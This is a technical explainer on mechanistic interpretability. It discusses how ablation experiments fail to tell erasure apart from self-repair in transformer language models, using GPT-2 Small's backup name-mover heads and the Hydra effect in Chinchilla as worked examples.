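# Telling erasure from self-repair in transformer language models

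## The residual stream, ablation, and how effects on the output are measured

Researchers have reported both erasure and self-repair in transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. In erasure, a later part of the network responds to an earlier part's output by adding a vector that cancels some or all of it. In self-repair, a researcher disables an earlier part, and later parts change in a way that compensates for some of the loss. Both terms come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the computations trained networks perform. The field's usual experiment, disabling one part and measuring what changes later in the network, can produce the same numbers for either process. To see why, readers need to know fairly exactly how the parts of a transformer combine and what a measured "effect" is.

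### A running sum

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer computes a new vector from the current one and adds the result to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers communicate.

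At any one position, then, the final state of the stream, r, is a plain sum:

r = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here c₀ is the embedding and every other c is the output of one component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds a vector to the stream, whether a whole layer, one attention head or a single neuron. The stream can be divided at any of these levels, because a layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads or neurons.

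A component "reads" the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores the rest, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. An attention head can read at one position and write at another. It computes a value vector (v = W_V x) from the stream at each position it can draw on, takes a weighted average of those vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights, called the attention pattern, come from comparing a query projected from the stream at the current position with a key projected from the stream at each source position. The heads in one layer run in parallel and independently.

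An MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. The simplest kind of neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weight vector and passes the result through a function that returns roughly zero for negative inputs. It then multiplies its output weight vector by the function's output and adds the product to the stream. Llama, Gemma and other recent models use gated neurons, which take dot products with two input weight vectors and multiply the results together.

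### From the final sum to logits

At the end the model normalises r and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a score per token, the logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The usual normalisation is LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

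LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of r, σ their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added for stability), γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does without the subtraction of the mean. The same sort of operation also sits in front of every attention and MLP layer.

All of this is linear except the division by σ, the normalisation scale. Researchers therefore fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices and write the logit of a given token as

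logit = (w · r)/σ + b = (w · c₀ + w · c₁ + … + w · cₙ)/σ + b

with w standing for that token's row of W_U after the folding, and b for a constant. Each component has its own share, w · c/σ, and the shares add up to the logit. The one thing that spoils the bookkeeping is σ. It depends on the whole stream, so altering a single component slightly changes the share of every other.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Rushing and Nanda therefore centre the logits, subtracting their average before measuring anything. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do the same in *The Hydra Effect*, which gave one form of self-repair its name.

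### The proposal that some components free up space

The residual stream is a running sum, so what a component adds stays there until a later component adds its negative. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain a hundred neurons for every stream dimension, and the later layers contain about as many. Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be in high demand. They suggested that some neurons and heads might therefore do "memory management", reading a direction that another layer has set and writing its negative to clear the direction for reuse.

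Elhage and colleagues worded the idea tentatively ("hints", "may"), and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) later described it as speculation on their part. The paper by Elhage and colleagues was mostly about small models with no MLP layers, and it supported the idea with a footnote about weights. According to the footnote, some neurons have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. Some heads attend mainly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V, so for certain directions they write back a reversed copy of what they read. Elhage and colleagues also noted there that these neurons and heads might delete information only under certain conditions, which is different from general cleanup.

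For a head, the proposal depends on V-composition, in which an earlier component's output reaches the head's value input and becomes part of what the head moves and writes. An earlier output can also reach the query or key input (Q- and K-composition), but there it changes where the head attends.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) computed the cosine similarity between the input and output weights of every MLP neuron in 12 models. The similarity is near 1 if the neuron writes the direction it reads and near −1 if it writes the opposite direction. They call neurons with a similarity near −1 "depletion" neurons. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. For example, if the residual stream represents a guess that the next word is "review", a depletion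 neuron that detects this guess typically writes the negative of the "review" direction back to the stream.

That makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't establish it. Weights show what a neuron would do to a direction if it were present, but not which component wrote that direction or how much of it is removed on real text. Even the sign of the effect is less certain than the label "depletion" suggests, because the activation functions in these models dip slightly below zero, so a depletion neuron that receives a weak "minus review" can write more of the same. Gerstner and Schütze connect depletion with a late stage in which the model sharpens its prediction, which may have nothing to do with freeing space.

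Janiak and colleagues define erasure in three steps. A component writes to the residual stream, later components read and use what it wrote, and an erasing component then removes it by reading it and writing a negative version. Other authors drop the second step. Rushing and Nanda require only that a later component partly negates an earlier one and that the earlier one causally affects the later one. This excludes two components that write opposing vectors only because both depend on a third, earlier component.

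### Ablation

Researchers intervene on a component to find out how it causally affects the output. Ablating a component means replacing its output c with another vector c̃ during the forward pass, then running the rest of the network from there. In zero ablation, c̃ is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over a batch of inputs, which keeps whatever the component adds regardless of the text and removes only the part specific to this text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Rushing and Nanda take the replacement from other passages of pretraining text. McGrath and colleagues take replacements from 15 other prompts and average, since a single replacement gives noisy results. The three kinds of ablation differ in how far they push the network from states it would reach by itself, which matters a good deal for telling erasure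 from compensation.

### Direct effect and total effect

Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the correct token. Part of the drop may come from losing what the component itself contributed to that logit, and part from later components that now receive a different input. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with the notation of causal inference, in which do(Z = z′) means forcing the variable Z to the value z′:

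total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Y is the logit, u the prompt, Z the component's output and M everything else in the network. The first line describes an ordinary ablation, where everything downstream may respond. In the second, the experimenter replaces the component's output and resets M to m(u), its values in the clean run (the forward pass with no intervention). Because nothing else can respond, the component can affect the logit only directly.

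If σ also keeps its clean value, all the unchanged terms of the sum in the second line cancel, leaving w · (c̃ − c)/σ. For zero ablation this equals −w · c/σ, the negative of the component's share of the logit. Rushing and Nanda call the share the "direct effect", DE = w · c/σ, and write ΔDE for its change under ablation. Their usage is handier because a head with a direct effect of 0.5 adds half a logit to the correct token.

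Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect without ablation. It divides the component's output from the clean run by the clean scale and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, so one forward pass is enough for every component. Because this calculation skips all the later layers, it leaves out indirect effects. A head that only supplies information to a later head may score close to zero even if the prediction fails without it. A component at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect on the prediction, since its output can get there only through an attention head. Attribution can also overstate a component's effect, which matters more for erasure. If a later component cancels what an earlier component wrote, the earlier component's score doesn't change. Janiak and colleagues trace this error to a hidden assumption that a direction, once written, stays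 in the stream until the end.

Baroni and colleagues use a stricter direct effect that includes the change in σ. They subtract c from the final stream and recompute the normalisation. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, attribution for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small missed that stricter value by an average of 49% of its typical size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error fell to zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, so the change in σ accounts for all of it. The error may matter less in practice than it sounds. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares direct unembedding with a method that alters only the path from a component to the logits. For the neurons it examined, the two methods gave nearly the same pattern but different magnitudes. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, keep σ at its clean value when they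 compute direct effects, so their figures for self-repair include any effect of a change in σ on the logit.

### Self-repair as a difference

If no later component depended on an ablated head, and the scale stayed put, the logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. One would expect the real loss to be at least that large, because removing a component may also break others that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family: ablation cost less than the direct effect implied. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap:

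self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, so its new direct effect is close to zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means something downstream has made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

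Self-repair can be negative or exceed the head's own contribution. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, meaning that later components did worse without the head. If it had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head contributed. They saw such overshoots on individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the measure misses much of what heads do, because it tracks only direct contributions to a logit. If a head's work is to feed later heads, the network might replace that work without any of it counting as self-repair.

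Since the logit is a sum of shares, the 0.3 equals the total change in the direct effects of all downstream heads and MLP layers, plus whatever the changed scale contributes. Suppose that the scale hardly moved and that one MLP layer accounts for the whole amount. That layer may have contributed −0.3 in the clean run, cancelling part of what the head wrote, and zero after the ablation, when there was nothing left to cancel. Or it may have contributed zero in the clean run and +0.3 after the ablation. Self-repair is 0.3 in both cases because the formula contains only the change, so it can't distinguish a layer that was erasing before the ablation from one that started compensating afterward.

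## Why one ablation cannot tell erasure from compensation

McGrath and colleagues use a very small causal model to show the problem. It has an input u, a component x that copies the input, and an output y. The output receives x directly, and it also receives the output of a function f that stands for everything downstream of x:

y = x + f(x, u), with x = u in the clean run

They ask which functions would leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to zero, so that x has a total effect of zero. Two simple ones do:

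- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In the erasure network, x writes u and f writes −u in the clean run, and neither writes anything after x is ablated, so y is 0 in both runs. In the self-repair network, x supplies u in the clean run and f supplies it after the ablation, so y is u in both runs. All of the input reaches the output through x in the clean run of the self-repair network, while none does in the erasure network. Yet the ablation gives the same measurements for both: the direct effect of x falls by u, the contribution of f rises by u, and measured self-repair is u.

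The self-repair function writes the whole of u whenever x differs from u at all, so it keeps the output steady only against complete deletion. If the experimenter doubled x instead of deleting it, y would be 3u. This suggests that interventions other than deletion could be more informative.

### Four units under the same ablation

Compensation in real models is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that contributes x to a logit and a causally downstream component that contributes −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Zero-ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and self-repair is 0.7x. They call this anti-erasure because the self-repair comes from the second component having nothing left to erase.

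Different units can produce the same figures. The table below compares that eraser with three alternatives, with u = 1. The table is this report's own illustration, not experimental data, and only the eraser's −0.7x comes from Rushing and Nanda's example.

| Downstream unit | Clean run (x = 1) | Ablated (x = 0) | Doubled (x = 2) | Total effect of ablating x | Measured self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
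| Partial eraser: f = −0.7x | f = −0.7, y = 0.3 | f = 0, y = 0 | f = −1.4, y = 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backup: f = 0.7 only when x = 0 | f = 0, y = 1 | f = 0.7, y = 0.7 | f = 0, y = 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Corrector: f = 0.7(u − x) | f = 0, y = 1 | f = 0.7, y = 0.7 | f = −0.7, y = 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Common-cause opponent: f = −0.7u | f = −0.7, y = 0.3 | f = −0.7, y = −0.7 | f = −0.7, y = 1.3 | −1 | 0 |

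For the eraser, the backup and the corrector alike, ablating x costs 0.3 and the unit's own contribution rises by 0.7.

The common-cause opponent takes its input from u, not x, so it keeps writing −0.7 after the ablation and the output drops by the full direct effect of 1. Rushing and Nanda's requirement of a causal link rules it out as an eraser. In every clean run x equals u, so the opponent's −0.7u exactly matches the eraser's −0.7x. More clean prompts therefore wouldn't separate the two, but the ablation does here.

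The clean contribution is enough to separate the eraser from the backup, because it is −0.7 for the eraser and 0 for the backup. It also separates the eraser from the corrector, but for that pair the experimenter needs its actual level. The formulas for the eraser and the corrector differ by 0.7u, which doesn't involve x, so any change to x moves both contributions by the same amount. Deleting x raises both by 0.7, halving it raises both by 0.35, and doubling it lowers both by 0.7. An experimenter who recorded only changes from the clean run could try every value of x and never tell the two units apart.

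The backup and the corrector both write nothing in the clean run, but here varying x does help to distinguish them. If x is doubled, the backup still writes nothing and the corrector writes −0.7, which removes part of the excess. If x is halved, the backup writes nothing and the corrector writes 0.35. Halving is the weaker test because a backup might switch on gradually. A unit that writes 0.7(1 − x) when x is below 1, and nothing above that, would match the corrector at every value from 0 to 1, so only raising x above 1 would distinguish them. But doubling x can also push a network beyond the activations it produces on ordinary text, where a unit's output may stay flat just because it has reached its limit.

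Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, the same output derivative and the same effect when ablated alone. They differ only once the components that normally do the job are removed. Ablating the backup then changes the output, while ablating the irrelevant component still doesn't. At x = 1, the backup in the table is indistinguishable from a unit that never writes. The proof concerns the extreme case of a perfectly dormant backup, and the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small do contribute something in the clean run.

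### An ablation as one point on a line

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a deletion tests only a single dose, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input. So they vary the writer's signal gradually.

Their method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let the writer's activation be a on the prompt under test and a′ on its partner, with m the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to some value v then gives a dose of

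λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The clean run is λ = 1. At λ = 0 the writer carries no information about which of the two answers is right, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. A downstream unit that responds in proportion follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the unit's contribution to the answer, γ is how strongly it responds to the writer, and "own" is what it contributes when the writer's signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight. Most of the units that responded in their experiments were counterweights, though they studied one true-or-false task at one answer position.

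If we treat x in the table as λ, the eraser and the corrector both have a slope of −0.7, so both are counterweights. They differ in the intercept, which is 0 for the eraser and 0.7 for the corrector. A negative slope alone therefore doesn't establish erasure. The unit must also oppose the writer's signal in the clean run, where λ = 1, which requires own + γ < 0. The common-cause opponent has an intercept of −0.7 and a slope of 0, and the backup doesn't follow a line.

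The formula also shows that an experimenter may know little about the dose in an ordinary ablation. Suppose the writer's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it, and an eraser downstream would then erase more. Mean ablation at v = 2 would give a dose of 0 on both. An ablation can therefore remove, reverse or amplify the signal, and an average over prompts may mix these effects.

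### Two opposite errors

A compensator can be mistaken for an eraser because its output also changes when the experimenter ablates something upstream. A rise of 0.7 fits both. Deleting the component from the clean run would distinguish them, because y would rise from 0.3 to 1 if the component were an eraser and stay at 0.3 if it were a compensator.

McGrath and colleagues suggested that late MLP layers in their Chinchilla model perform erasure, and they had better evidence than the change after ablation alone. These layers already had a strong negative effect on the top token's logit in the clean run, and the effect weakened when the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the token. Neither a plain backup nor a common-cause opponent fits that pattern. Even so, a layer's total effect can mislead, because a layer with a positive total may still contain neurons that erase.

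When an ablation lowers a logit less than expected, we cannot tell the cause from the size of the shortfall alone. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and removed the components that contributed most to its predictions. The logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of what their summed contributions implied. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different once the others are gone. That may well be right, but those components could be adding new support for the token or no longer lowering its logit. Because the measurement uses raw logits, some of the shortfall may also come from the final normalisation.

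The opposite mistake is to conclude from a small total effect that the writer was unimportant, when the ablation also stopped whatever was erasing the writer's output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the logic behind this mistake, though not in these terms. Ablation tests whether the output would have differed without the component, and this kind of dependence isn't always transitive. In an example that Mueller credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder because the hiker would also have lived without it.

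Complete erasure has the same structure. The eraser's output depends on x, and y depends on the eraser's output, but y doesn't depend on x. If we ablate x and measure only y, we see no effect, even though x determined everything the eraser wrote. Mueller expects dependence not to be transitive in most neural networks, because few intermediate components are the only route between two points in the network.

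A backup hides the writer's effect for another reason. Mueller points out that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, because removing one leaves another to produce it.

The same −0.3 therefore means something different in each case. With the partial eraser, it correctly measures x's net contribution to y, since y is 0.3 with x and 0 without it. With the backup, x supplies all of y in the clean run, so −0.3 understates its contribution by 70%. The erased writer may also have other effects. Components between it and the eraser may have used its output at full strength, perhaps for a different token's logit or at a later position. On another prompt, the eraser might not act at all.

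Rushing and Nanda leave open what a component's "true effect" is. If a component has a large direct effect but later ones fully repair its loss, it could count as irrelevant or as important but compensated for. They think this does limited practical damage to circuit analysis (finding the small set of components behind a behaviour). Such work mainly has to decide whether a component belongs in the set, a few components matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete. Borderline components may still be misclassified. But McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the error is largest for the components that researchers most want to find.

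### What would count as deliberate erasure

Opposition between two components is common and can arise in many ways. It counts as deliberate erasure only if it meets four criteria: the removal happens in the clean run, the writer's output causes it, it is selective for what it removes, and the model learned it in training. "Deliberate" here does not imply intention.

A component that already opposes a writer in the clean run is not a backup or a corrector, because those write nothing until something disturbs x. But this opposition alone is weak evidence of erasure, because it is so common. Oskin found that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. With so much cancellation, a search for components that oppose a given writer will nearly always find some.

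Showing that the writer's output x causes the suspected eraser's response rules out a common-cause opponent. This requires an intervention that changes x but not u, and ideally changes only what the suspected eraser reads. Janiak and colleagues did this for attention heads by removing the writer's output from the erasing heads' value input and leaving it in place everywhere else. An ordinary ablation is less specific, because it can change a unit's output by changing the output of some third component further along.

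Selectivity concerns what else the unit removes. Suppose the residual stream contains x and an unrelated signal z. A unit that writes −0.7x shrinks only x, and a unit that writes −0.7(x + z) shrinks both, but both units pass the tests for presence and causation. A unit that shrank the entire stream by the same proportion would erase nothing in any useful sense, because the next normalisation would divide by a smaller number and undo the shrinkage. Later components would then read almost the same input as they would without the unit.

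Oskin gives a reason to take general shrinkage seriously. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the state it received, regardless of which token the model is about to predict. Such a map could write back part of a writer's output with its sign reversed, without targeting that writer in particular. Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress a losing candidate at positions with two plausible next tokens, and found none. The losing token was opposed no differently from any other. This result concerns tokens at the output, so it doesn't rule out selective erasure of other directions earlier in the network. But it shows why a selectivity test needs comparison directions, since a 70% reduction in x is little evidence of selective erasure if everything else also fell by 70%.

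The last criterion, learning, excludes opposition that arises by chance or from the architecture. Chance alone is unlikely to produce much opposition, because two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, far from −1. But directions in a trained network aren't random, so it's fairer to compare with other units in the same layer. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely a writer's output direction matches the directions a downstream unit reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in that unit's layer. They found that closer matches tended to have steeper slopes.

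This places the coupling in the trained weights, but training may not have favoured it for its own sake. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, then found that part of the effect came from the arithmetic of LayerNorm. They suggest that some of the rest may also be a by-product of pushing the model into states it never reaches on real text.

Even if a unit met all four criteria, we might not know its purpose. It might free a direction for reuse, as Elhage and colleagues proposed, or lower the model's confidence in its most likely token, which would fit the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues observed. A unit with either purpose could write −0.7x. To support the reuse explanation, we would need evidence that later components write something else into the cleared direction and that the model does worse when the old content stays there. To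 support the confidence explanation, we would need evidence that the model's probabilities become less accurate without the erasure.

A mechanism's training history doesn't settle what it does for the finished model either. McGrath and colleagues make this point about the Hydra effect using a framework from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who separated how a behaviour works and develops from what it is good for and how it evolved. The effect protects against damage that never occurs when the model is in use. They conjecture that it may have helped only during training, if gradient descent occasionally broke components and the network did better when others could compensate.

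## Later heads and layers that take over: backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case of self-repair came from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

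### Name movers and the heads that oppose them

A model can solve the task by finding every name so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced most of the model's performance to a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the queries of later heads, which steers their attention away from "John" and towards "Mary".

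Those later heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are the name movers (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). They attend to a name and copy it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence, which raises that name's logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and unembedded the result. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

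Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. Backup name movers contribute little in the clean run, and the researchers found them only by ablating the name movers.

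The team used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits. They replaced one head's output with the output it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, held every other attention head at its clean output, and measured the change in the logit difference. The MLP layers and the normalisation could still respond, so the result is not quite the direct effect defined earlier. A head scores lower if an MLP layer cancels part of what it wrote.

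### What happened without the name movers

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known ones at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was correct. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these three heads were the main ones writing the answer.

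The loss was also small or absent in later measurements. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three heads reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. *MURANO* (2026), which describes software for interpretability experiments, reports that mean ablation of the same heads raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated. Several heads that had made small positive contributions in the clean run became the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the correct name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now had a positive effect.

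Both changes raise the logit difference, but only the backups' change is takeover, in which a later component does work that the ablated one used to do. A negative head that opposes less does no new work. One way to separate them is to split each head's rise at zero. If a head's contribution goes from d in the clean run to d′ after the ablation, then

released opposition = min(d′, 0) − min(d, 0)

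new support = max(d′, 0) − max(d, 0)

and the two add up to d′ − d. A head that goes from −1 to −0.4 has released 0.6 of opposition, while a head that goes from 0.1 to 0.7 has added 0.6 of support. Head 10.7 crossed zero, so it did some of both. Even its new support needn't involve copying "Mary", because a negative head that turns its attention to "John" lowers John's logit, and this also raises the logit difference.

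McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, ablated the name movers, recorded the change in every downstream head's contribution, and divided each change by the total. Even in this example, which gave backup heads their name, 39% of the compensation among attention heads came from the two negative heads, whose normal role is to oppose the answer.

Group ablations in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also suggest that the backups can't fully replace the name movers. On IOI prompts, mean-ablating the two negative heads alone raised the margin by 2.270. Ablating them together with the name movers raised it by only 0.136, so with the negative heads gone, removing the name movers lowered the margin by about 2.1 logits. The backups were intact in both cases, so if they could fully compensate, the drop should have been close to zero. The 2.1 doesn't cleanly measure the negative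 heads' share, though, because removing them may also change what the backups do.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as backup name movers because they belonged to no other group in the circuit and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They selected heads by the size of this effect, not by how much it had grown, so a head could qualify even if the ablation had not increased its effect.

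Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and write both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate this variety thoroughly.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the ablation. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so their output is the same whether or not the name movers are present. If their measured effects rose, the cause must be further downstream, in the MLP layers or the final normalisation. The clearest candidates for takeover are 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, which copy the correct name and come late enough to respond to at least two of the name movers.

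To find what makes the later heads change, McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to estimate how a name mover's output affects later heads' attention to the name it has just copied. By their estimate, the output makes backup heads attend to the name less and negative heads attend to it more. Without the name movers, then, backup heads should attend more to the name and copy it more strongly, while negative heads should attend to it less and suppress it less. On this account, a backup head writes more after the name movers are removed because their output no longer reduces its attention to the name, so the head needs no way of detecting damage.

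It isn't clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they respond to the prediction itself, the "Mary" direction that the name movers write. They intervened on the name movers' output and passed part of the resulting change to the queries of later heads, either only the "Mary" direction or everything except it. Removing the "Mary" direction made little difference for most backup heads, so the signal that restrains them must lie mostly in other directions. The team did not identify what those directions represent.

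This leaves open whether a backup switches on when the name movers fail or responds to them all the time. Gong and colleagues describe the heads as dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the reported backup is a coupling already active in the clean run.

Backup heads also make circuits harder to judge, because a circuit can reproduce the intact model's behaviour while missing every head that compensates for damage. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the smaller circuit still came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference. But when they knocked out further groups of heads, the whole model did much better than the smaller circuit, because it still had heads that could compensate.

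### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. One prompt names Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of", and the answer is "baseball". They tracked the logit of the token the model ranked highest in the clean run.

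For each prompt, they recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer at the final position. Then they resample-ablated one layer, let the rest of the model run, and recorded all the direct effects again. They averaged the results over replacements from 15 other prompts.

In their main example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 increased substantially, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, now lowered it less. They call the increase in the later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit the name is imperfect, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model doesn't fully recover.

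To measure the whole response, they defined the compensatory effect, which adds up the changes in every downstream layer's direct effect. If the experimenter ablates attention layer m, it is

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l > m
  + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l), for l ≥ m

where ΔDE is again the change in direct effect under ablation. The MLP sum includes layer m because each block's MLP layer comes after its attention layer. If the experimenter ablates an MLP layer instead, both sums start at m + 1.

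For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict the compensation from the ablated layer's direct effect. The relationship was weak for early layers, because they have almost no direct effect even though ablating them does a lot of damage. It was also weak for the last layers, which have few layers after them to compensate. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

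That 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of what an ablation removed, the fit would explain 100% of the variance. The slope of the line shows how much the later layers restored, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. Around the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If ablating a layer removed one logit of direct support, the top token's logit would end up only about 0.3 lower.

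These results come from whole-layer ablations on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda later ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across several model families and sizes. But the amount differed so much between heads that they reject any fixed rate of repair, such as 70% for every late head.

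Even for a single head, repair varied widely between tokens. In some heads, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit. Ablating single heads did not give cleaner results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that it would and that ablating whole layers was too drastic. Their measure covers every source of compensation, including the final normalisation, so it shows that compensation is widespread but not how much of it comes from later heads and layers taking over.

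### What the compensatory effect adds together

The compensatory effect has the same problem as measured self-repair because it measures only changes. Suppose that, after an ablation, one attention layer's effect goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and one MLP layer's effect goes from −0.6 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.7, of which 0.3 is new support and 0.4 is reduced opposition. McGrath and colleagues state that their 70% figure combines the Hydra effect with reduced erasure by MLP layers.

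The regression can't distinguish erasure from self-repair either, because an eraser that removes 70% of what the ablated layer writes and a backup that replaces 70% of what goes missing both give a slope of 0.7.

McGrath and colleagues split the response by layer type and found that the balance changed with depth. When they ablated earlier layers, changes in attention layers played a considerably larger part. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response had become more predictable than the attention layers' response, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that perform erasure. Roughly equal numbers of attention and MLP layers follow layer 23, so a shortage of attention layers doesn't explain this.

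So the study's best-known figure, the 92% at layer 23, mostly describes MLP layers that opposed the top token in the clean run and opposed it less after ablation. It is evidence of a very regular response to ablation, but only weak evidence of takeover. Better evidence for takeover comes from attention layers whose effects grow after ablations earlier in the model, such as layer 20 after the ablation of layer 18.

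But a change in an attention layer's direct effect isn't necessarily takeover, because that effect is the sum of its heads' effects. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small contains a name mover (10.0), a negative name mover (10.7) and four of the backup heads. An experimenter who ablated 9.6 and 9.9 and recorded only layer 10's total would see it rise, but couldn't tell how much of the rise came from backup heads copying more and how much from 10.7 opposing less. The same could be true of layer 20 in the Chinchilla model. McGrath and colleagues did not measure individual heads, but they list doing so as a next step.

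MLP totals hide differences between neurons in the same way. They also don't show which layer's output the MLP was cancelling. The MLP might specifically cancel what the ablated attention layer wrote, or it might lower the leading token regardless of which layers promoted it. Either effect would weaken once ablation removed the attention layer's support for that token.

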